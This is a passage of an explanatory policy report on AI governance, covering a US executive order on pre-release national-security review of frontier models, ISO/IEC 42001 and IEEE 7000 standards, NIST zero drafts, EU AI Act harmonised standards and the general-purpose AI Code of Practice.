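| 3 | The developer, if it wishes | It asks the government whether a model in development is covered |
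| 4 | The developer | It gives the government access for up to 30 days |
| 5 | The developer and the government | They select "trusted partners" to receive the model early |
| 6 | The developer | It releases the model more widely |

The order counts the 30 days in step 4 back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as many news reports say, so the public may wait longer. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and used the whole period, trusted partners would get it on 31 March and everyone else later. A draft of the order had asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

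Trusted partners get the model early so they can fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model to find them. A power company, for example, might use it to test its own control systems. A related part of the order created a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE.

The order doesn't specify which models it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also points out that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

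The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing sources, that open-weight models are exempt for now. The exemption is strange on security grounds because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Officials told companies that they might include open models later.

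### Is the review really voluntary?

Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or any requirement to get permission before releasing a model, so a developer can refuse the review without breaking the order.

The order doesn't change the government's other powers, though. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a lawsuit, and its *Complaint* (2026) says the department's directive led to a worldwide suspension of access within ninety minutes. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

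The government can stop a company from selling a model abroad even if the company refused to show it the model, and a company deciding whether to volunteer will remember that. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model that month. Those companies may have cooperated willingly, since no developer wants its model to cause a disaster, but a request from an agency that can suspend the product is hard to call voluntary.

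### The framework that the government has not published

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was final but did not describe its contents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials previewed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some attendees felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, according to Mitchell.

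The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News checked again. By then, Protect Democracy had sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but nearly everything of interest was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

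On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, refused to release the framework itself. It sent a list of the 30 records it was withholding, 60 pages in all, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the list contains:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
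- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 records, totalling 46 pages, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a model before release.

As of early November, the government had not published the framework, though the public knew its title, date and length. In the list, the messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already approving partners while they were writing the rules. The government also says that the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that an organisation has a better chance of early access if it already buys from the developer.

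The government withheld the framework partly under FOIA's first exemption, which protects properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with an official's earlier explanation for the secrecy, given in August, according to Protect Democracy: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Perhaps the official was wrong, or only parts of the document are classified, or the government classified it later. US rules allow officials to classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds for withholding the framework.

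### The case for secrecy

The argument for hiding the benchmark is strong. Public tasks could end up in models' training data, a problem that CAISI's private benchmarks help to avoid. A published threshold would let a developer tune a model to score just below it. Publishing the tasks might also show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA fears most.

There is also a decent argument for hiding the trusted partners' names. A hospital group that holds an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability is an attractive target, and it would be safer if thieves didn't know it had the model.

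These arguments don't justify hiding the procedure. A company could learn how to apply for a review, how long each stage takes and how to challenge a decision without learning anything about the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of AI regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy also say that the framework is still evolving, but NIST publishes its drafts while they are still evolving.

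The government says that it can't separate out any part of the records for release. This is hard to believe of all seven pages of the framework, because at least one of them presumably says that participation is voluntary, a fact that has been public since June.

Secrecy also harms safety and competition. As Protect Democracy argues, independent researchers can't tell whether the review looks for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they can't point out any gaps. Small developers may not know what the government expects until they have built a model. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the text.

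### Should the NSA set the standard and also apply it?

The order requires the NSA's director to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model, but it is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The key sentence says only that the director makes "such a determination", and under a later clause, developers ask "the Federal Government" about their models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. If a model can pass a benchmark task by exploiting a bug in the test, the NSA might classify a harmless model as covered, or set the threshold too high and miss a dangerous one. A developer could complain about the first mistake but would have little reason to complain about the second.

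Early access to models would also benefit the NSA even when the review does nothing for public safety. The agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a model that is unusually good at hacking would help it break in. But few organisations understand advanced hacking as well as the NSA does, and it already has staff cleared to see classified tests. The order requires the director to consult CISA and White House officials, but not to agree with them.

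The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the government's standards as a third party, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have the right expertise and secure buildings, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. However, they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the centres that the Federation names. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they are less likely to tell the NSA that it is reviewing too many models.

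An assessor would also take time, and 30 days is already short for testing a complex model. The government could avoid most of the delay by having the centre check the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then check a sample of the decisions.

The Federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A rural water utility could then see whether it qualifies for early access, and the government would not have to reveal its benchmark or name any existing partner.

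## What do the international standards from ISO, IEC and IEEE require?

The main international AI standards govern how an organisation manages its AI, not how well its models behave. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose safeguards, record why it chose them and check its own work. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard. IEEE, an association of engineers, has a separate series that includes a standard for designing individual systems.

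### Who writes the ISO and IEC standards?

ISO and IEC created their joint AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Each member country's national standards body casts one vote, so a small country's vote counts as much as China's. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, which must vote, and 16 observers.

Each country comments on drafts through a national "mirror committee", according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. In the United States, a committee of INCITS, a standards body for information technology, works out the American position. A company that wants to change an ISO text therefore usually has to persuade its own country's committee first. The company also pays for its experts' time and travel.

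The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member of ISO. It also runs SC 42's secretariat, which organises meetings and circulates drafts, but this does not give it a second vote. An ANSI subsidiary accredits firms that certify companies against 42001, and ANSI sells the standards in its web shop.

Other bodies can join SC 42's discussions but cannot vote. ISO lists IEEE, the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among them. A consumer group that wants a say in how its country votes has to join the national committee, where companies may have far more staff available for the work.

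The standards bodies sell most of their finished texts, and the sales help to fund them. ISO (2025) charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39-page ISO/IEC 42005.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the international text of December 2023 unchanged. The standard shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that follows one of those can extend its existing procedures. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the method as "plan, do, check, act", a cycle that managers repeat indefinitely.

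The table applies the cycle to the lender from the AI RMF example, which wants a language model to screen loan applications.

| Stage | What 42001 requires | What the lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set a scope, policy, roles, objectives and risk criteria; assess risks and choose controls | Limit the gap in wrongful refusals between two groups to 2 percentage points |
| Do | Put the controls into practice; repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise | Test the model before launch and again when the supplier updates it |
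| Check | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review the system | Compare refusals each month and have another department audit the process |
| Act | Correct failures, deal with their causes and look for similar ones | Find out why the model marks down people with several part-time jobs, and check its other models for the same fault |

An organisation that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 must carry out internal audits and management reviews, though it chooses its own objectives. Organisations that use the NIST AI RMF can leave out any part that doesn't suit them.

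ISO/IEC 42001 also requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it. The White House has told NIST to remove the subject from the AI RMF.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

To assess risks, an organisation needs criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies risks that affect its AI objectives, then estimates how likely they are and how they would affect the organisation, individuals and society. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

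The impact assessment concerns people and society, not the organisation. It covers the effects of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. The organisation must record the results and consider them in its risk assessment. For the lender, the main risk might be a $5 million fine, while the main impact might be that a family can't buy a house. A separate impact assessment makes it harder to ignore the family when a fine is unlikely. However, the lender can decide which outsiders, if any, see the results.

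The AI RMF lets a lender choose its tolerance after seeing the test results. ISO/IEC 42001 makes this harder without clearly forbidding it. The standard places risk criteria in the planning stage, but its introduction says that the order of the requirements doesn't imply the order for carrying them out. It also requires that repeated assessments be able to produce comparable results, which is difficult if the lender keeps changing its tolerance.

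The lender can also choose a loose limit. If it had allowed an 8-point gap from the start, recorded that choice and got its managers' approval, the original model's 5-point gap would not by itself breach 42001.

### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
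| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computing power and skills that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess a system's effects on society throughout its life |
| System life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let outsiders report harm |
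| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to the system's intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers |

Most controls are a single sentence, and Annex B gives advice on carrying them out. For reporting concerns, it recommends anonymous or confidential reports, protection from reprisals, and qualified staff with the power to investigate. An organisation can depart from this advice without having to justify doing so.

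No organisation has to use all 38 controls. It works out which ones its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. It can also write its own. The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. Part of the lender's might look like this:

| Control | Does it apply? | Reason |
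|---|---|---|
| A.5.4: assess impacts on individuals | Yes | A wrongful refusal could cost someone a home |
| A.7.2: manage data for developing AI | No | The lender does not train or adjust the model |
| A.10.3: check that suppliers fit the lender's approach | Yes | Another company developed the model |
| The lender's own control: compare refusals monthly | Yes | Annex A contains no specific test of fairness |

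If the lender later retrained the model on its own loan files, its reason for excluding A.7.2 would no longer hold, and a good auditor would notice. The statement is probably the most useful document for a sceptical customer because it shows which controls the company left out, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

### What the related standards add

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) supplies the vocabulary. It is the only document that 42001 lists as a normative reference, so its definitions are part of what 42001 requires. They cover both technical terms and roles. The lender is an AI customer, the company that developed its model is an AI producer, and a person whose application the model reads is an AI subject. Identifying these roles early helps settle who has to do what. For example, a lender can't document how someone else selected the training data, but it can ask the supplier for that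 information.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk and adapts ISO's general risk management standard, ISO 31000. It can help readers of 42001 decide how much risk to take and run the whole risk management process. It consists of recommendations, so a company can't get a certificate for following it.

ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments in much more detail than 42001. The contents list from ISO/IEC (2025) includes when to do an assessment, who approves it, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and how to record unintended uses, affected people, benefits and harms. The standard also includes a template. In the lender's case, an unintended use might be a branch manager setting interest rates from the model's scores, a use nobody has tested the model for.

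ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, contains rules for the bodies that certify companies against 42001.

### Who audits the company, and who checks the auditor?

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages, looking first at its processes and readiness and then at evidence of what it does in practice. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the documents used for this check, including ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through an international organisation, which since January 2026 has been the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

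India's accreditation board has turned the rules in 42006, and the older general standard behind it, into a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The main ones are:

- The certification body may not advise its client on managing AI, do its internal audits or outsource the certification audit.
- Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for four years or more, and must have a minimum of one year's experience with AI.
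- If the client withholds source code, data or other sensitive records, the certification body must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit must wait.
- A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full renewal audit in the third.

The auditors must also determine whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. If the lender's objective is a gap below 2 points, they should look for evidence that the lender met it. They therefore check results as well as paperwork, but against a target the company set.

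The company also chooses and pays its certification body, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Two safeguards reduce this pressure without changing who pays. The ban on consulting removes one source of it, and accreditation helps with the rest, since a certification body that passes everyone could lose its accreditation.

Anyone can sell certificates without being accredited. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) quotes a Canadian certifier who warns about cheap offers of this kind. The British standards body BSI describes ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Both certifiers sell accredited certificates and so benefit from these warnings, but they are right that a customer has little reason to trust an auditor that nobody has checked.

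### An example: Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance, which ANAB had accredited, issued the certificate. This was about six months before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 appeared.

The certificate is evidence that an independent auditor examined Anthropic's management system and found it met the standard. For example, the company has a process for assessing risks and impacts and has made people responsible for it. This helps business customers, who would struggle to check Anthropic's internal procedures themselves.

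Anthropic's announcement of its certificate lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its framework. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has procedures for such testing. It doesn't show which tests a model passed, or whether Anthropic's limits on risk are strict enough, so it is not evidence that any version of Claude, Anthropic's model, is safe. Judging a model's safety requires evidence about the model itself, such as CAISI's measurements of how well Opus 4.8 could exploit browser flaws.

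Anthropic also doesn't need a new certificate for each new model. A certified company has to tell its auditor about major changes to its management system, but it can release a much more capable model without changing that system. Under 42006, certificates must now carry a statement that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Under the general auditing rules, a certification audit is not a check of legal compliance.

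Anyone relying on a certificate should check its scope, because a company can limit its management system to part of the business. They should also check the version of the statement of applicability, because it determines which controls the auditor examined. The public can check whether a certificate is valid in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 listing dated 21 October 2025.

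### How IEEE 7000 differs

IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for handling ethical concerns while a team designs a system. In outline, the team:

1. describes how the system will work and whom it will affect;
2. finds out which values are at stake for those people, and ranks them;
3. turns the important values into requirements that engineers can build and test;
4. designs the system to meet them, treating a threat to a value as a risk;
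5. keeps people informed about what it decided and why.

For step 2, the team considers the system from the standpoint of several ethical theories, including those concerned with consequences, duties and character.

Suppose the lender's team talks to applicants and learns that people with irregular incomes want a chance to explain them. "Respect" is too vague to program, but the team can write a requirement that applicants get seven days to reply before a refusal becomes final. That would help people with several part-time jobs before anyone had measured a gap between groups. A lender using only 42001 might find the problem later, through a test or a complaint.

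The two standards complement each other because ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation and all the AI within its chosen scope, year after year, while IEEE 7000 applies to the design of one system. The weak point of IEEE 7000 is step 2, where the company decides whom to consult and which values take priority when they conflict. A team that spoke only to loan officers would probably produce different requirements from one that consulted more widely.

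Other standards in the series cover subjects such as transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. Individual experts or organisations, rather than countries, vote on IEEE standards, but ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as one of their own standards in 2022.

### Why NIST writes "zero drafts"

NIST began its zero drafts project in March 2025 because people kept telling it that AI standards take too long to write and that too few kinds of people help write them. Fixing both problems is difficult because consulting more people usually takes more time. NIST's solution is to consult widely before the formal process starts, then give a standards body a nearly complete text.

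NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft, revises it and submits it as a proposal. It takes input by email, at listening sessions and from the NIST AI Consortium, which has a task group on the testing draft. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST initially offered four topics and chose two.

| Topic | Progress |
|---|---|
| Public documentation of datasets and models | Extended outline in September 2025; first full draft in July 2026; comments closed on 16 September 2026 |
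| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline published; NIST listed no full draft on 30 July 2026 |
| Concepts and terms for AI systems | Not chosen; NIST may return to it |
| Technical measures against the risks of synthetic content | Not chosen; NIST may return to it |

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the documentation draft, provides templates that list what a developer should or could tell the public about a dataset or model. NIST also considered covering whole AI systems but left them out to narrow the scope. The testing draft will give organisations a general way to plan tests but won't recommend particular methods.

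NIST does not expect to maintain the documentation draft after handing it over. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) says the agency will then have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body. This is a real loss of control, since other countries could remove the parts NIST cares about most. But US agencies are directed by law to prefer private standards, and foreign governments are more likely to adopt a text from ISO than one from an American agency.

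NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to publish its first full draft. ISO standards often take two or three years, so even if a standards body accepted the documentation draft in early 2027, the final text might not appear until 2029 or 2030. The zero draft would save time only if it cut more time from the formal stage than NIST spent preparing it.

### Slow, expensive and too general?

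SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020 and 45 by April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. The committee has sped up, but it still leaves gaps. The rules for certifiers came out 19 months after the standard they apply to, so Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the rules to approve its first certifier.

The committee's chair, Wael Diab, presents its work as a general base on which other groups can build standards for fields such as healthcare and finance. This is reasonable for 42001, because a requirement to assess risks before deployment makes as much sense for a model from 2026 as for one from 2023. It is less convincing for testing, where a method can become obsolete within months. ISO/IEC JTC 1 also holds workshops with AI researchers and start-ups, and says several new projects have come out of them.

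A price of 181 francs matters little to a bank, but more to a journalist, a small charity or a rejected applicant who wants to know what the bank's certificate means and may need several standards to find out. ISO and IEC put their terms and definitions online, and the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes the full Indian edition of 42001 on its website. IEEE goes further, offering several standards in the 7000 series for free, which suggests that charging readers isn't the only way to fund this work.

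The most serious complaint is about frontier models. A developer that follows 42001 has to consider foreseeable misuse, which for a highly capable model should include cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Annex A has no control specifically for measuring dangerous capabilities or protecting a model's weights from theft, both objectives in the US institute's draft guidance on misuse. An auditor with one year of AI experience would also struggle to judge whether a test of a model's biological capabilities was any good, though the certification body can bring in a specialist.

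The Standards Council of Canada concedes part of this. According to Sartoretto, the council learned from a pilot that 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with criteria an auditor can test, like those that already exist for food safety. No comparable scheme for frontier models is in general use. SC 42's projects have included an amendment to add generative AI to its vocabulary and a specification for red-teaming. These would help developers describe and test their models but wouldn't define when a model is too dangerous to release.

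## How do European standards become part of the law?

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. These standards are voluntary, but if a company follows one that the European Commission has approved and cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption.

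By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard under the Act, on quality management. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate route through a code of practice.

### From a legal requirement to a standard

A system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of several listed purposes, including hiring, education and judging whether a person should get credit. If the lender from the AI RMF example built its screening tool in the EU, it would count as the tool's provider and take on most of the duties.

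Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the essential requirements. They cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10, for example, tells providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't name a statistical test. The EU has written product laws in this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The details then go through five steps:

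1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more European standards organisations. It sent the first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025.
2. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Their members are national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU, such as BSI.
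3. The national members collect comments on a draft during the "enquiry" stage, and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity.

Seven Commission officials are registered observers in JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. They explain the law but do not write the text or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it cannot interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal requirements. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

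The presumption has limits. Following a standard on quality management doesn't create a presumption about the quality of a company's data. An authority can also overturn the presumption with evidence. If the lender followed every relevant standard and its model still wrongly refused far more people in one group, the authority could act.

### What must a company do if it doesn't use the standards?

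A provider that does not follow the European standards must show in some other way that it meets each of the AI Act's requirements, and must describe its solutions in detail in the system's technical documentation. In effect, the company writes its own standard and hopes that the authorities will accept it. A large developer may have the lawyers and engineers to do this, but a small one will usually find it cheaper to buy the European standard.

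For some biometric systems, the choice also affects who assesses the system. A provider that applies the harmonised standards in full may do the assessment itself. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The lender would assess its own system either way, because the Act requires only an internal check for credit and most of the other listed uses.

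Even without a standard, the Act is stricter than the AI RMF about testing, because Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. The lender could not find a 5-point gap in wrongful refusals and then set its limit at 8 points. It could choose 8 points in advance, but it would have to defend that number as appropriate for judging credit.

### Which standards are ready?

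The Commission's request covers ten subjects. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft and "EN" a finished European standard.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Main document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft; enquiry version dated May 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
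| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

JTC 21 has done more work than the table suggests, with 18 published documents and 35 in development listed on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But many of these do not answer the Commission's request. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would help the lender show that its data are sound.

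### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system with thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, testing procedures, data management, monitoring after release, and reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate because it was already available and covers some of the same topics.

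BSI (2026) compared Article 17 of the EU AI Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and found nothing in either standard about a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment. Article 17 also requires procedures to design, verify and validate each high-risk system, while ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concerns the organisation.

The two standards also have different aims. Under 42001, a company sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. In the European standard, "quality" means compliance with the law, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a start-up sells credit software and sets an objective of processing applications quickly. A 42001 auditor can check whether it met that objective and considered the effects on applicants. An auditor using EN 18286 should also check whether the start-up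 has a working procedure for meeting each of the Act's requirements, including those that protect applicants' fundamental rights.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard. It sent the draft, prEN 18286, to enquiry in October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission then cited it, and according to Digital Policy Alert it became applicable on 14 October. The standard is not sector-specific, so makers of hiring software and makers of medical software can both use it.

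A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have to start again. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft had annexes that matched its provisions to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so the company could see what it still had to add. It would still have to maintain procedures for two overlapping standards, one for customers around the world and one for European regulators. This duplication is irritating, but the alternative was to give legal weight to a standard that omits parts of the law.

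The lender might need EN 18286 less than the start-up would. If EU financial law already sets rules for the lender's internal governance, following them satisfies most of Article 17. The lender would still have to meet the article's requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

### Late standards and new deadlines

In 2023, the Commission requested the standards by 30 April 2025. The quality management standard was the first to reach enquiry, six months after that deadline. The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, so companies risked having to comply before they could read the standards.

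In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". It saves time, but a standard might be published with a flaw that a consumer group had found during the enquiry. EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the final vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

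The EU also moved the deadlines through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of high-risk duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
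| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before their duties began. This is fair to companies that want to comply, but less fair to people denied a job or a loan by a bad system, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. It also sets an awkward precedent, because companies that help write the standards have now seen that late standards lead to later duties. There is no evidence that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

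The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. The final law sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if most of the standards in the table are still drafts.

The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that doesn't match the request or protect fundamental rights well enough. The Commission can do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard and doesn't expect to within a reasonable time. Following the specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity. A company that uses its own solution instead must justify it as at least equivalent.

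Common specifications would be quicker than waiting for JTC 21 and would make the Commission directly responsible for the text. However, the Commission would have to settle technical questions that specialist committees have argued about for years, such as how to measure robustness.

### Do companies dominate JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. It traced 55% of them to companies or consultancies and 9% to civil society. Companies have a similar share of the NIST AI Consortium, but NIST publishes the consortium's member list, while outsiders cannot see JTC 21's. JTC 21's standards are voluntary, like NIST's guidance, but once they are cited, a company that follows them gains a presumption of conformity with the law. That law concerns discrimination and other fundamental rights, which are harder to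 treat as engineering questions than the strength of a lift cable.

The group complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working papers. It argued that the public should be able to see who wrote harmonised standards, partly because the EU's Court of Justice had treated such standards as part of EU law in a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*.

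The European Commission (2025) had said earlier that CEN-CENELEC's members can see the participant list and minutes on an online platform, but that personal data protection and copyright prevent wider sharing. Anyone interested could register with their national standards body and ask to take part. In August 2025 the Commission department responsible for digital policy added that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Both answers can be true, because the list gives each expert's national body, which need not reveal their employer. If so, even the officials observing the committee may lack an official record of whose interests each expert represents.

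CEN and CENELEC reply that the process is inclusive, pointing out that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. The trade union confederation ETUC confirms part of this in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), which explains that people from a member country can comment on a draft without belonging to their national standards body. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

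Company experts also have less formal power than one might expect from their number, because national bodies cast the votes and the Commission can refuse a bad text. But these checks come after the experts have written a draft, and companies can afford to send more people to the drafting meetings.

The case for publishing the affiliations is strong. Companies would keep their seats and the committee its expertise, and readers could judge whether a clause came from someone who would benefit from it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

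### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk standards cover systems with a particular use. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Articles 53 and 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply broadly to general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

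Under the safety chapter, a developer looks for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It defines levels of risk, explains which ones it would accept, and commits not to develop, release or use a model if the risks are unacceptable. The developer still decides which risks are acceptable, as it does under the US institute's guidance on misuse, but it must explain its choice to a regulator.

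| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

This list of selected companies follows Tech Policy Press, which calls xAI by the name of its sister company, X.

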